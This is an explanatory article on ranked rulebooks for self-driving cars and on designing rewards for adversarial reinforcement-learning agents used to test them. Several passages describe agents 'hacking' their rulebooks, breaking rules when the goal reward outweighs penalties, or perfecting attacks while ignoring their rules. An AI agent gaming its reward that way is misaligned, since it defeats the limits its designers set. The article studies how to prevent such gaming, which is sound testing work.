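Trace D is the worst, although it breaks only one rule. A, B and C each do worse than D on a lower-priority rule, but they do better on the collision rule, which outweighs this.

B is better than C because it does better on both speed and lane keeping. A and B are incomparable because A does worse on lane keeping, B does worse on speed, and they do equally well on the only rule that could compensate. A and C are incomparable for the same reason.

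The rulebook doesn't specify how A ranks against B or C. This is different from a tie, because if A tied with both, B and C would have to tie with each other, but B is better than C. The rulebook has two best traces, A and B, because no other trace is better than either of them.

### From a partial order to a total one

Planning and training methods often need a complete ranking of the rules. Engineers get one by *refinement*, adding priorities where the rulebook has none. In the example, they have to decide whether speed or lane keeping ranks higher.

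| Decision | Traces from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Speed above lane keeping | A, B, C, D |
| Lane keeping above speed | B, C, A, D |
| Equal, scored as speed + 1 × lane | A, B, C, D |
| Equal, scored as speed + 2 × lane | B, A, C, D |

B stays above C in every row, and D stays last. Censi and colleagues prove that, in general, three operations never reverse a preference already in the rulebook: adding a priority, merging equal rules with a suitable formula, and adding a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule anywhere else can reverse one. If a new rule about following distance went to the top and C kept a better distance than B, C would rank above B.

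Only A's position is arbitrary. A comes first or third depending on a decision that the original rulebook did not contain. Ten rules that are all incomparable can be ranked in 3.6 million ways.

When the ranking is total and has no equal rules, outcomes follow a *lexicographic order*: they are compared on the most important rule first, and each lower rule only breaks ties. Wongpiromsarn (2026) notes in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that any rulebook can be refined into a total order, and that the best option under the refined order is also a best option under the original. But the refined order can exclude other options that were also best. In the example, both A and B were best, but each ranking in the table puts only one of them first. An adversary trained on a single ranking may therefore learn to leave its lane but never to speed, or the reverse. A tester who wants both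 kinds of attack may have to train with both rankings.

A strict order also gives weight to trivial differences. If speed ranks above lane keeping, a car that exceeds the limit by 2.9 m/s and spends a minute in the wrong lane is preferred to one that exceeds it by 3 m/s and stays in its lane. Wongpiromsarn's *Risk-Aware Rulebooks* deals with this by giving each rule a threshold and counting only violations above it. In one of its examples, a car approaches pedestrians on a pavement and can avoid any collision by braking hard or by moving one metre sideways. Lane keeping ranks above comfort and traffic flow. The car should brake if the lane-keeping threshold is below one metre and move over if it is a metre or more, so the threshold can change the decision even when the ranking stays the same.

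### Who sets the order

In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, the order of the rules determined which vehicle a car would hit. They gave the planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. At 9.5 m/s, the car could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it chose to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic there, at a higher expected speed.

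They conclude that engineers should not make such choices alone. In their view, after a public debate, national or global regulation should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, and manufacturers can settle the rest. They consider every priority below human safety open to discussion. At the time, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and the researchers estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

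The order of lower-priority rules can also have large effects. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) ranks arriving on time above keeping to the lane, so a car stuck behind other traffic should change lanes instead of waiting. If those two rules were swapped, the car should wait.

The tester normally sets the priority order of an adversary's rules. Qin and colleagues want the rules to reflect how difficult the test should be, and they give both speed rules equal priority in their cruise-control experiment.

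### Fitting the order to human judgements

*ScenicRules* tests whether a rulebook matches what people consider good driving. Its 19 rules can be partially ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so Chang, Beyazit and colleagues sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups. These include safety-critical rules such as avoiding collisions, road compliance, and "social interpretability", which covers driving that others can easily predict.

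The researchers compared the rulebook with human preferences in the Reasonable Crowd dataset, which contains 92 scenarios. Each scenario has several possible trajectories, and people judged which of two they preferred. The researchers left out the two lowest-priority groups of rules, progress and comfort, because of limitations in the data. The remaining five groups, in their default order, agreed with the human preference in 80.9% of comparisons. A random forest, a machine-learning model trained on such preferences, reached 82.3%. The median annotator agreed with the aggregate preference about 84% of the time, so the rulebook matched that preference almost as often as a typical person did.

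The researchers then let a program adjust the order separately for each scenario. It tried swapping every pair of groups, kept the swap that raised agreement most, and repeated this until no swap helped. Safety-critical rules stayed at the top throughout.

| Order of the groups | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|
| Default order for all scenarios | 80.9% |
| Order for each scenario, swapping neighbouring groups only | 85.1% |
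| Order for each scenario, swapping any two groups | 86.0% |

Trying every possible order gave no better result than the last row. The improvement suggests that people's priorities depend on the situation, but this evidence is limited because the researchers appear to have measured agreement on the same preferences they used to choose the orders. Each scenario has 24 possible orders of the four movable groups, including the default, so choosing the best one cannot lower agreement on those preferences. It is therefore unclear how well the orders would predict judgements in new scenarios.

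A wrong order can also result from a badly written rule. In one scenario, several pedestrians come close to the car, and the default order favours a lane change to give them more room. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the lack of space. The program then ranked social interpretability above the group that contains the clearance rules. This matches the human judgement, but the researchers point out that a rule that distinguished the car's violations from those of others could have prevented the error.

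The wording of a rule also mattered elsewhere. When the researchers checked whether the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell from 81.0% to 79.0%.

All these judgements are about how a self-driving car should drive. Nobody asked the annotators which rules a test adversary should break first.

### Customs that depart from the law

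Qin and colleagues mention two driving customs that a rulebook could include, although both are illegal. In a "Pittsburgh left", a driver waiting to turn left goes as soon as the light turns green, ahead of oncoming cars that have the right of way. In a "California stop", a driver slows down at a stop sign but rolls past it.

STL can express customary driving rules as easily as legal ones. The legal rule for a stop sign is that a car must stay behind the line until its speed has dropped to zero. Replacing zero with 2 m/s permits a rolling stop. For the Pittsburgh left, the legal rule is that a turning car must stay out of the junction until the oncoming lane is clear, and the customary version adds an exception for the first car during the first few seconds of green.

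Engineers could instead rank a rule such as "do not hold up traffic" above the duty to give way. But this is less precise than the exception and permits far more than the custom does. An adversary could then cut in front of oncoming cars whenever waiting would cause a delay.

Sometimes following the law and following custom both carry risks. Wongpiromsarn describes a motorway where the limit is 65 mph but most people drive at 80. A car there must either obstruct traffic or break the law. If test adversaries always stay below 65 mph, the system under test never faces the faster traffic it would meet on that road.

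### Restricting the adversary or scoring the system

Qin and colleagues give each adversary its own rulebook, which it should violate as little as possible. *GENESIS-RL* (Yang, Beck and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a rulebook to score the system under test, and its learning agent receives a higher reward when the tested car violates the rules more.

The agent in *GENESIS-RL* sets the fog, rain, water on the road and position of the sun in a driving simulator, while the tested car uses cameras to detect other vehicles. The rulebook's two rules forbid collisions and coming within five metres of the car in front. In 50 test runs in a town the agent hadn't seen during training, the tested car violated the rules more on average in the agent's weather than in sunshine or random weather. In some runs it never detected the car ahead, and in others it detected that car too late or lost track of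 it.

The rule against collisions has a weight of 500 and the rule against following too closely has a weight of 100. The program multiplies each weight by the tested car's speed. Collisions usually count for more, but the ranking is not strict. In a single time step, following too closely at 30 m/s scores 3,000, while hitting the car in front at 4 m/s scores only 2,400 even if both rules apply. The next section explains how engineers choose rewards that avoid such reversals.

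The rulebook also doesn't keep the weather realistic, so the researchers limit each change to 5% of a setting's range per step. The agent can still go from no fog to the thickest fog in 20 steps of a 512-step episode.

*ScenicRules* also scores the system under test, with a method that follows the ranking more closely. Each broken rule adds 2ᵐ points, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. In a strict ranking of four rules the points are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds more points than breaking the other three together. The size of a violation does not affect the score. In the benchmark's ordinary traffic scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, a simple rule-based planner broke at least one rule in 77% of runs, but its average score was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means breaking every rule. The percentage of runs with a violation is therefore a poor measure of how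 dangerous its driving was.

Neither kind of score shows whether the car could have done better. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues propose testing this by keeping the movements of the other road users fixed and searching for a trajectory that ranks higher under the rulebook. If they find one, the car fails. A car that hits someone can therefore pass if the search finds nothing better. But the method also fails a car when the alternative is only slightly better, so they suggest adding a "provisional pass" for cases that need a closer look.

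Testers can use both kinds of rulebook in one experiment. Qin and colleagues' general formulation includes both, although for training they reduce the tested car's rulebook to a single specification. The two rulebooks can contain different rules or rank them differently. A tester might let an adversary exceed the speed limit slightly, as many drivers do, and still count the same excess against the tested car.

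## Turning the order of rules into a reward

A reinforcement learning algorithm maximises a single number, so engineers usually have to express a ranking of rules through the sizes of rewards and penalties. Giving important rules larger weights is not enough. In *GENESIS-RL*, following too closely could outscore a slow collision. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) similarly weights the rules of a rulebook in a learning driver's reward, using coefficients between 0 and 1 that are larger for higher-ranked rules. Whether such a reward preserves the ranking depends on how large the sum of the less important terms can get over an episode.

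An adversary's reward must also include its goal of making the system under test fail, and this goal must be ranked alongside the rules. Qin and colleagues' solution in the 2020 version of their paper adds up a penalty for every broken rule, while the 2021 version penalises only the most important broken rule.

### Tiered penalties

The 2020 version sorts the adversary's rules into tiers of equal importance, numbered upwards from 0 for the least important. At each time step, the adversary receives

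r = λ_g F − Σ λⱼBⱼ

where F is 1 if the adversary has reached its goal and 0 otherwise, λ_g is the goal reward, Bⱼ is the number of rules in tier j that the trace so far breaks, and λⱼ is the penalty for each of them.

The formula printed in the paper penalises traces for satisfying rules instead of breaking them. It multiplies each penalty by an indicator that equals 1 when the trace *satisfies* the rule, so the lead car in the cruise-control test would lose points for staying within the speed limit. The paper's explanation in words matches the corrected version above.

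Qin and colleagues want to stop the adversary from "hacking" its rulebook, that is, breaking a rule because the goal is worth more than the penalty. In an episode of N steps, the adversary can earn at most Nλ_g from its goal. They therefore require

λ₀ > Nλ_g.

If this holds, breaking even the least important rule for a single step brings the episode's total below zero. An adversary that follows every rule never scores below zero, so it always scores higher than one that breaks a rule.

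The paper's only requirement for the higher tiers is that the penalties be larger, which does not guarantee the ranking. If the penalty per step is 1,010 for breaking the least important rule and 1,500 for breaking the next one, an adversary that breaks the lower rule for two steps receives a total penalty of 2,020. It would do better to break the more important rule for one step.

The same reasoning gives the missing condition. Compare a trace that breaks one rule in tier j for one step with a trace that breaks only rules in lower tiers. In the worst case, the trace with the more serious violation also reaches the goal at every step, which gives it a total of Nλ_g − λⱼ. The other trace never reaches the goal and breaks every lower rule at every step. If tier i contains mᵢ rules, its total is −NΣmᵢλᵢ, summed over the tiers below j. The ranking holds in every case only if

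λⱼ > N(λ_g + Σmᵢλᵢ).

For the lowest tier the sum is empty, and the condition becomes λ₀ > Nλ_g again. For higher tiers the required penalty rises steeply. With a goal reward of 10, episodes of 100 steps and one rule per tier, a penalty of 1,010 is enough for the lowest tier. The next tier then needs a penalty of more than 102,000, and the one above that needs more than 10.3 million.

The cruise-control experiment used a goal reward of 10 and a penalty of 100 for each of the two speed rules. These values meet the paper's condition only if an episode has fewer than ten steps.

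This may have done little harm. The formula checks each rule on the whole trace so far, so a car that exceeds the speed limit once is penalised at every later step as well. If the lead car speeds to cause a collision, it loses 100 points per step once it speeds and gains only 10 per step once the failure occurs, so it cannot gain overall. The condition matters when the violation follows the failure. A car that caused a failure lawfully, collected 10 points at each of eleven steps and broke the limit in the last one would finish with 10 points, more than a lawful car that caused no failure.

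### Discounting and delayed penalties

The condition on the lowest tier also ignores the discount factor, which makes later penalties count for less. A discount factor of 0.95, episodes of 100 steps, a goal reward of 10 and a penalty of 1,010 satisfy the condition. But at the start of the episode, a single goal reward at step 5 is worth 10 × 0.95⁵, or 7.7, while a penalty at step 99 is worth 1,010 × 0.95⁹⁹, or 6.3. A trace with both has a positive total, so it scores higher than a lawful drive without a failure. The penalty would have to be about 1,240 to prevent this.

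Training would produce such behaviour only if the manoeuvre that causes the failure makes the later violation unavoidable. If the adversary could still avoid the violation at step 98, it would do so, because by then the penalty counts for almost its full 1,010 points. The relevant delay is therefore the time between the adversary's last chance to avoid a violation and the violation itself. This is usually a step or two for a speed limit, but it can be much longer for a rule against blocking a junction, because a car may enter behind a queue well before the light changes.

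Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large a penalty must be for a given delay. They assume that once a violation has become unavoidable, it occurs within H steps. From then on, the agent receives −C at every step and nothing else. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, an action that leads to a violation can be worth at most

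[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ),

because the best case is H steps of the highest reward followed by the penalty for ever. Staying safe is worth at least r_min / (1 − γ). Safe actions are therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 10 and a discount factor of 0.95, C must exceed 6.7 for a delay of 10 steps and 1,679 for a delay of 100 steps.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a related result for deterministic systems. If there is an upper limit on the delay, some finite penalty is large enough, and raising it further does not change which safe behaviour is best. The penalty they derive grows exponentially with the delay.

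These guarantees are weaker in a random environment, where even the best policy may sometimes break a rule. *ROSARL* (2023) derives the smallest penalty that makes the best policy minimise the probability of a violation, and finds that this penalty depends on how much control the agent has over what happens. Some popular algorithms also reward the agent for varying its actions. With these algorithms, according to *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a large penalty makes violations rare but does not rule them out.

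A penalty is also a poor way to set *how often* an adversary breaks a rule. A tester might want an adversary that speeds in a tenth of episodes, as some real drivers do. Massiani and colleagues give a small example in which an agent can take a reward that leads to a failure, and the risk limit allows this with a probability of 10%. The best policy always takes the reward if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all probabilities are equally good, including the desired 10%.

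### Penalising only the highest broken rule

The 2021 version by Qin and colleagues gives one reward for a complete trace s. There are two cases:

- if s keeps every rule, R(s) is the reward for the adversary's goal
- if s breaks any rule, R(s) = −n|ρ_min|.

Here n is the number of rules that rank no higher than the most important broken rule, including that rule. ρ_min is the minimum robustness, the margin of the worst possible violation. The paper prints the penalty as −nρ_min, without the absolute value. But violations have negative robustness, so the minus signs would cancel and the adversary would get the largest reward for breaking the most important rule.

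The paper's soundness lemma concerns two traces, s₁ and s₂, that both break rules. Let c₁ be the most important rule that s₁ breaks and c₂ the most important rule that s₂ breaks. If c₁ ranks below c₂, then R(s₁) > R(s₂).

The proof is by counting. Every rule that ranks no higher than c₁ also ranks no higher than c₂, so n₂ is at least as large as n₁. The rule c₂ counts towards n₂ but not towards n₁, so n₂ is larger and trace s₂ has the larger penalty.

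These penalties stay small because violations of lower-ranked rules cannot add up. With ten strictly ranked rules, the penalty for breaking the top one is only ten times the penalty for breaking the bottom one, regardless of episode length. But once the adversary has broken a more important rule, lower violations add no penalty. If the speed limit ranks above lane keeping, a speeding adversary can leave its lane without added penalty. It can also drive even faster, because the penalty does not depend on the size of the violation.

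The adversary receives the goal reward only for traces that follow every rule, so it gets none for a failure it causes by breaking one. The order of the rules therefore ranks violations but does not determine whether causing a failure justifies breaking a rule.

If the adversary can keep all its rules at once, as the lead car can, its best trace breaks none of them and is the same under every ranking. The ranking still matters early in training, when the adversary breaks rules by accident, and in situations where the rules conflict. In a conflict, the adversary would learn to break the least important rule it can, but it would have no reason to make the system under test fail. Tiered penalties still give it one, because a failure adds to the score whether or not the adversary has broken a rule.

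*KG-ASG* (2026) applies a similar all-or-nothing condition when selecting test scenarios. It discards candidates that break traffic rules or exceed physical limits, then compares the rest by attack strength.

### Preserving the whole ranking

A third reward distinguishes every combination of broken rules. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed it for a self-driving car's own planner, not for an adversary. It requires a strict ranking of N rules, with rule 1 the most important:

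R = Σ [ aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N ]

The robustness of rule i is ρᵢ, and step(ρᵢ) is 1 if ρᵢ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Each rule that the trace satisfies earns a fixed number of points, and this number grows by a factor of a with each step up the ranking. The terms ρᵢ/N add up to the average robustness, which distinguishes between traces that satisfy the same rules. Every robustness value must lie between −a/2 and a/2, so Veer and colleagues first compress the values to between −1 and 1.

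The table compares this reward with the penalty for the highest-ranked broken rule. It uses three rules, a base of a = 2.1 and |ρ_min| = 1, and leaves out the small robustness term.

| Rules broken | Penalty for the highest broken rule | Rank-preserving reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | No penalty; the goal reward applies | 15.8 |
| 3 | −1 | 13.7 |
| 2 | −2 | 11.4 |
| 2 and 3 | −2 | 9.3 |
| 1 | −3 | 6.5 |
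| 1 and 3 | −3 | 4.4 |
| 1 and 2 | −3 | 2.1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −3 | 0 |

The highest-rule penalty scores a trace that breaks only rule 2 the same as one that breaks rules 2 and 3. The rank-preserving reward separates them by 2.1 points, so an adversary that has to break rule 2 still has an incentive to follow rule 3.

The base must be large enough that each rule is worth more than all the rules below it combined. With a base of 1.5, the three rules would be worth about 3.4, 2.3 and 1.5 points, so keeping rules 2 and 3 would earn more than keeping rule 1 alone. Any base below 2 fails in this way once there are enough rules.

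Veer and colleagues prove that a base above 2 always works. Let k be the most important rule on which two traces differ, and suppose that trace X keeps it and trace Y breaks it. Both traces earn the same points for the rules above k. For rule k itself, X earns aᴺ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ and Y earns nothing. In the worst case for X, it breaks all the lower rules and Y keeps them all, which earns Y

a(aᴺ⁻ᵏ − 1)/(a − 1).

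Because a − 1 is greater than 1, this is less than aᴺ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − a, so X leads by more than a. The two average robustness values can differ by at most a, so they cannot reverse the result.

The printed proof omits the case where the traces differ only on the lowest rule. X then leads by exactly a, not more. The theorem still holds because X's robustness on that rule is at least zero and Y's is negative, which keeps the difference between the averages below a.

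Each rule counts once per trace, so the weights do not depend on episode length. With six rules and the base of 2.01 that Veer and colleagues used, the top rule is worth about 66 points. Tiered penalties with six single-rule tiers and 100 steps would need a top penalty of roughly ten trillion.

The planner improves a trajectory by following the slope of the reward, but a step function is flat everywhere except at the jump. Veer and colleagues therefore replace step(ρᵢ) with the smooth sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−cρᵢ)). A large c makes the sigmoid steep, like a step.

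Their proof does not cover the smooth version, which can reverse the ranking when a trace only just keeps or breaks a rule. With two rules and their illustrative values of a = 2.01 and c = 30, a trace that keeps rule 1 by 0.01 and breaks rule 2 by 0.5 scores 2.1, while one that breaks rule 1 by 0.01 and keeps rule 2 by 0.5 scores 4.0, although it should rank lower. An adversary trained on the smooth reward could therefore learn to break its top rule very slightly. Training does not need the smooth version, because algorithms such as PPO and Q-learning use only the reward's value, not its slope.

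In simulation, the planner behaved as the ranking required. When a stationary vehicle blocked the lane, the car stopped if it was travelling slowly enough. Otherwise, it crossed the dashed line if the next lane was free and used the shoulder if it was not. But the reward has many local maxima, where any small change to a trajectory lowers the score even though a very different trajectory would score higher. The planner therefore compares 7,776 coarse trajectories before refining the best one. A learning adversary cannot make this comparison and might settle on a poor trajectory. *RuleFuser* (2024) later used the same reward with seven rules, again to plan and predict driving rather than to train adversaries.

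### The rank of the failure goal

Engineers could train an adversary with the rank-preserving reward by including "cause a failure" as one of the ranked conditions. Its position in the ranking would determine which rules the adversary gives up.

Suppose the adversary also has the collision, speed and lane rules from the earlier four-trace example, now strictly ranked in that order. The table shows its best behaviour in three situations where no lawful manoeuvre causes a failure. In each one, breaking the rule at the top of the column, or a more important rule, would cause a failure. These results are deduced from the order, not found by experiment.

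| Order of priority | Leaving the lane is enough | Speeding is enough | Only ramming works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, speed, lane, failure | Drives lawfully | Drives lawfully | Drives lawfully |
| Collision, speed, failure, lane | Leaves its lane | Drives lawfully | Drives lawfully |
| Collision, failure, speed, lane | Leaves its lane | Speeds | Drives lawfully |
| Failure, collision, speed, lane | Leaves its lane | Speeds | Rams the car |

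The adversary never breaks a rule ranked above the goal. It breaks a rule ranked below the goal only when it cannot cause a failure otherwise, and then it breaks the least important one that lets it cause a failure. With a base of 2.1 and the goal ranked just above the speed limit, a failure caused by speeding scores 30.8, and a lawful drive without a failure scores 26.0. If the goal and the speed limit trade places in the ranking, the two scores swap.

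Both rewards by Qin and colleagues place the goal below every rule, which suits a test of whether the controller can cope with lawful road users. To also test how it copes with drivers who drift out of their lane, a tester has to rank the goal above lane keeping. Ranking the goal above every rule brings back the ramming that the rules were meant to prevent.

With tiered penalties, the goal can take any of these positions if engineers treat it as its own tier. The goal reward must then exceed N times the combined penalties of all the rules below it, and the tiers above the goal must meet the condition derived earlier. The highest-rule penalty would need a redesign, because it gives no credit for a failure once the adversary has broken any rule.

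The closest experiments change weights rather than the ranking of rules. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020), a factor β multiplies the adversary's penalty for breaking traffic rules. With a small β, the adversaries ignored traffic law, and the crash rate fell as β rose. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) switches the adversary's reward for a collision from −1 to +1 as the tester raises the test intensity. Neither experiment moves the adversary's goal through the ranking one rule at a time, which a tester would need to do to choose which rules the adversary may break.

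### Rare rewards

The highest-rule penalty and the rank-preserving reward both depend on the complete trace, so the adversary receives them only at the end of an episode. A score of −2 after 100 steps does not show which acceleration was the mistake. Lawful failures may also be so rare at first that the adversary learns almost entirely from penalties. It can avoid penalties most easily by driving steadily and leaving the system under test alone. *RLVP* (2026) demonstrates this danger outside driving. Task success fell to zero in every run when agents trained on penalties alone.

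One remedy is to reward progress towards the goal. *Dynasto* (2026) trains an adversary to drive ahead of the tested car on a two-lane highway. At each step, the adversary receives a larger reward the further it reduces the gap below a calculated safe distance. It receives a bonus at the end only if the collision is valid under a set of temporal-logic criteria. If the collision is invalid, the program goes back to the moment when the adversary began the unsafe manoeuvre and penalises it for leaving too small a gap.

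The lowest penalty must also account for rewards for progress. If the adversary can earn 1 point per step for being close, on top of a goal reward of 10, the lowest penalty for a 100-step episode must exceed 1,100 instead of 1,000. Otherwise, the adversary could break a rule just to stay close.

Another difficulty is that the reward depends on the past. The lead car observes the distance and the two speeds, but it cannot tell from these whether it exceeded the limit ten steps ago. Under the highest-rule penalty, this determines whether a collision will earn anything. Q-learning uses the same table entry whether or not the car exceeded the limit, so the entry becomes an average that is wrong in both cases.

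*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) deals with this by translating an STL formula into a small automaton that tracks the relevant history. A speed limit would need only two states, "kept so far" and "broken". The agent observes the automaton's current state and the traffic, and receives a reward at each step. In the experiments, these agents satisfied their specifications more often than agents that received the recorded history and trained directly on robustness.

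### Very large weights

Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can discourage exploration and cause numerical problems, although in theory its size has no upper limit. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large penalty coefficients make the learning updates noisier and the agent too cautious.

Tiered penalties reach this point quickly. In the earlier example with 100 steps and a goal reward of 10, a fourth tier needs a penalty of more than a billion. Neural networks often use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are 64 apart at that size, so adding the goal reward to the penalty would leave it unchanged.

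In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) examined whether a ranking needs such steep weights. They studied a simulated driving planner with three tiers of rules, for safety, law and comfort, and a separate performance objective. A common rule of thumb weights the tiers 100:10:1. In nine of the eleven types of scenario for which they could calculate weights, nearly equal weights reproduced the ranking.

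The steep weights failed at the bottom of the rule order. Where the scenarios set a lower limit on the comfort weight, that limit was about 89, but the rule of thumb gave a weight of only 10. The planner could then gain more from performance than it lost by breaking a comfort rule. An adversary has the same problem when its lowest penalty is too small compared with the goal reward, however large its other penalties are.

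Nearly equal weights can work because a real situation offers only a few of the trade-offs that the worst-case condition allows for. But the trade-offs change as the traffic moves. Hajieghrary and colleagues found no single set of weights that stayed valid throughout an episode, and a valid set had typically stopped working by the next moment they checked. Their mathematics covers convex planning problems, which are particularly simple. It is probably even harder to choose weights for an adversary whose reward is fixed for the whole episode, since worst-case weights hinder learning and moderate weights sometimes reverse the ranking.

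The form of the penalty matters as well as its weight, w. Suppose an adversary gains g points for each metre per second by which it exceeds the speed limit. If the penalty is proportional to the excess x, the adversary's score is gx − wx, so it does best to stay within the limit whenever w is greater than g. If the penalty is proportional to x², the score is gx − wx², which is highest at x = g/(2w), so the adversary does best to exceed the limit however large w is. If g is 10 and w is 100, the excess is 0.05 m/s. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove a general version of this result for their planning problems.

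### Averages over many episodes

The rank-preserving reward orders individual traces correctly, but training maximises the average reward over many episodes, so avoiding frequent minor violations can offset a rare serious one.

In the earlier example with three rules and a base of 2.1, an adversary that breaks rule 2 in every episode scores 11.4. Another adversary keeps all its rules in 60% of episodes and breaks rule 1 in the other 40%, so it averages 0.6 × 15.8 + 0.4 × 6.5, or about 12.1. Training therefore favours the second adversary, even though it sometimes breaks the most important rule and the first never does.

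A larger base reduces the problem without removing it. With a base of *a*, the penalty for breaking rule 1 is *a* times the penalty for breaking rule 2, so an adversary that breaks rule 1 in fewer than 1/*a* of its episodes has a higher average reward than one that always breaks rule 2. With a base of 100, for example, breaking rule 1 in one episode out of 200 still scores better than breaking rule 2 in all of them. Many testers would accept that exchange, but for those who want strict priority to apply to probabilities too, no finite base is large enough in every case. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a general condition under which no single reward can represent a set of ranked preferences. The algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead give the agent a separate reward for each objective and maximise these rewards in order of priority.

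## Learning algorithms that keep ranked objectives separate

A training program that keeps a separate score for each rule and for the failure goal can apply the ranking when it updates the policy or chooses an action. Researchers have developed most of these methods for ordinary agents, such as a robot that must avoid obstacles on its way to a destination, and have used few of them on adversaries.

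### Filtering actions one rule at a time

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues give the agent a separate table of action values for each objective. To choose an action, the agent starts with all the available actions and works down the ranking. At objective i, it keeps only the actions that satisfy

Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ max Qᵢ(s, a′) − τ

where the maximum runs over the actions still left and τ is a small tolerance. The agent picks at random among the actions that pass every filter. As in ordinary Q-learning, it also tries a completely random action now and then.

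Suppose the lead car ranks a speed rule (with a minimum and a maximum) above a lane rule, and ranks both above causing a failure. In one state, it has learned the values below. For the two rules, each value is the negative of the expected violations.

| Action | Speed rule | Lane rule | Failure goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Brake | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Drift over the line | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
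| Swerve and stop | −0.90 | −0.30 | 0.95 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the speed filter removes "swerve and stop" and the lane filter removes "drift over the line". Braking then scores better than holding speed on the failure goal. If the failure goal ranked above the lane rule, the car would drift over the line.

With a tolerance of 0.005, the speed filter would also remove braking, so the car would hold its speed and give up a promising attack over a difference of 0.01, which could be an estimation error. But a large tolerance weakens the rules, because the agent can use it again at every step. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss on each of the two most important objectives is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, this bound is 1, which equals one full step of violation at the start of the episode if each step counts as 1. In the example, the bound covers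 both rules but not the failure goal.

Each table uses the usual Q-learning update, except that the maximum over next actions includes only actions that pass the filters of the more important objectives. Otherwise, the failure value of braking could include the value of a later swerve that the rules forbid.

The method converges to the correct ranked optimum if

- there are finitely many states and actions
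- all rewards are bounded
- every discount factor is below 1, or every episode ends
- the agent keeps trying every action in every state, with corrections that shrink at a suitable rate
- the tolerance is above zero but smaller than the difference between the true values of any two actions.

Nobody knows that last difference before training. Taken literally, the condition also fails whenever two actions tie exactly, although the lower objectives affect the choice only when there are ties. The condition presumably refers to the smallest difference above zero. The proof covers learning with tables, not with the neural networks that most driving simulations need.

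### Adjusting the weights during training

Like Q-learning, filtering suits a short list of actions. Skalse and colleagues also offer a policy-gradient version, which avoids comparing them. It trains the policy on the most important objective until its score K₁ settles at some level k₁. It then improves the next objective while keeping K₁ above k₁ − τ, and so on down the ranking. For objective i, it maximises

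Kᵢ + Σ λⱼ (Kⱼ − kⱼ + τ),

summed over the more important objectives j. The multiplier λⱼ rises while objective j is below its required level and falls, to no lower than zero, while it is above. The policy still follows a weighted sum at any given moment, but the algorithm adjusts the weights when a rule suffers, so engineers do not have to guess them in advance. In practice all the stages run at once, with slower learning rates for less important objectives.

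This version has the same convergence guarantee as the algorithm it builds on. With a basic actor-critic method, it converges to a local optimum under further conditions. With PPO and very wide two-layer networks, it approaches the global optimum.

The experiments used ordinary agents and compared both versions with three constrained methods, which maximise reward while keeping a cost within a set limit. Each method had ten runs per task.

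- **Balancing a pole on a cart.** The cart incurred a cost for leaving a safe zone. All but one of the constrained methods learned to be fairly safe. Among these, the value-based lexicographic method earned the most reward.
- **Crossing a grid with unsafe squares.** At each step, there was a 10% chance that the agent moved in a random direction. The value-based method was the safest but earned no reward at all. The policy-gradient versions earned the most, with about the same safety as two of the constrained methods.
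- **Driving through a busy junction.** Every method incurred about the same collision cost as a random agent, yet the agents still learned to earn more reward for reaching their destination.

An adversary that behaved like the value-based agent on the grid would obey its rules and never attack. The junction result is more worrying, because an adversary that could not learn its rules would still perfect its attack, the outcome the rules were meant to prevent. Skalse and colleagues describe this result as failing gracefully, since an agent that cannot improve on its first objective still improves on the second.

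### Thresholds and the Bellman equation

A tester may want an adversary only to keep violations below some level, not to minimise them. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) studies objectives for which improvement beyond a threshold has no value. A threshold is an absolute requirement, such as arriving within 30 minutes, whereas a tolerance is relative to the best possible result, such as arriving at most 20% later than the fastest route allows.

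At each objective, the filter now keeps every action whose value reaches the threshold. If no action does, the version in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) keeps the best remaining action, so the agent always has one to take. According to that paper, the choice of threshold may be somewhat arbitrary.

Thresholds undermine Q-learning because its update relies on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of the next state without regard to what happened earlier. Suppose an adversary may exceed the speed limit for two seconds per episode. If one car has used its two seconds and another at the same place and speed has not, they need different actions but share an entry in the Q-table.

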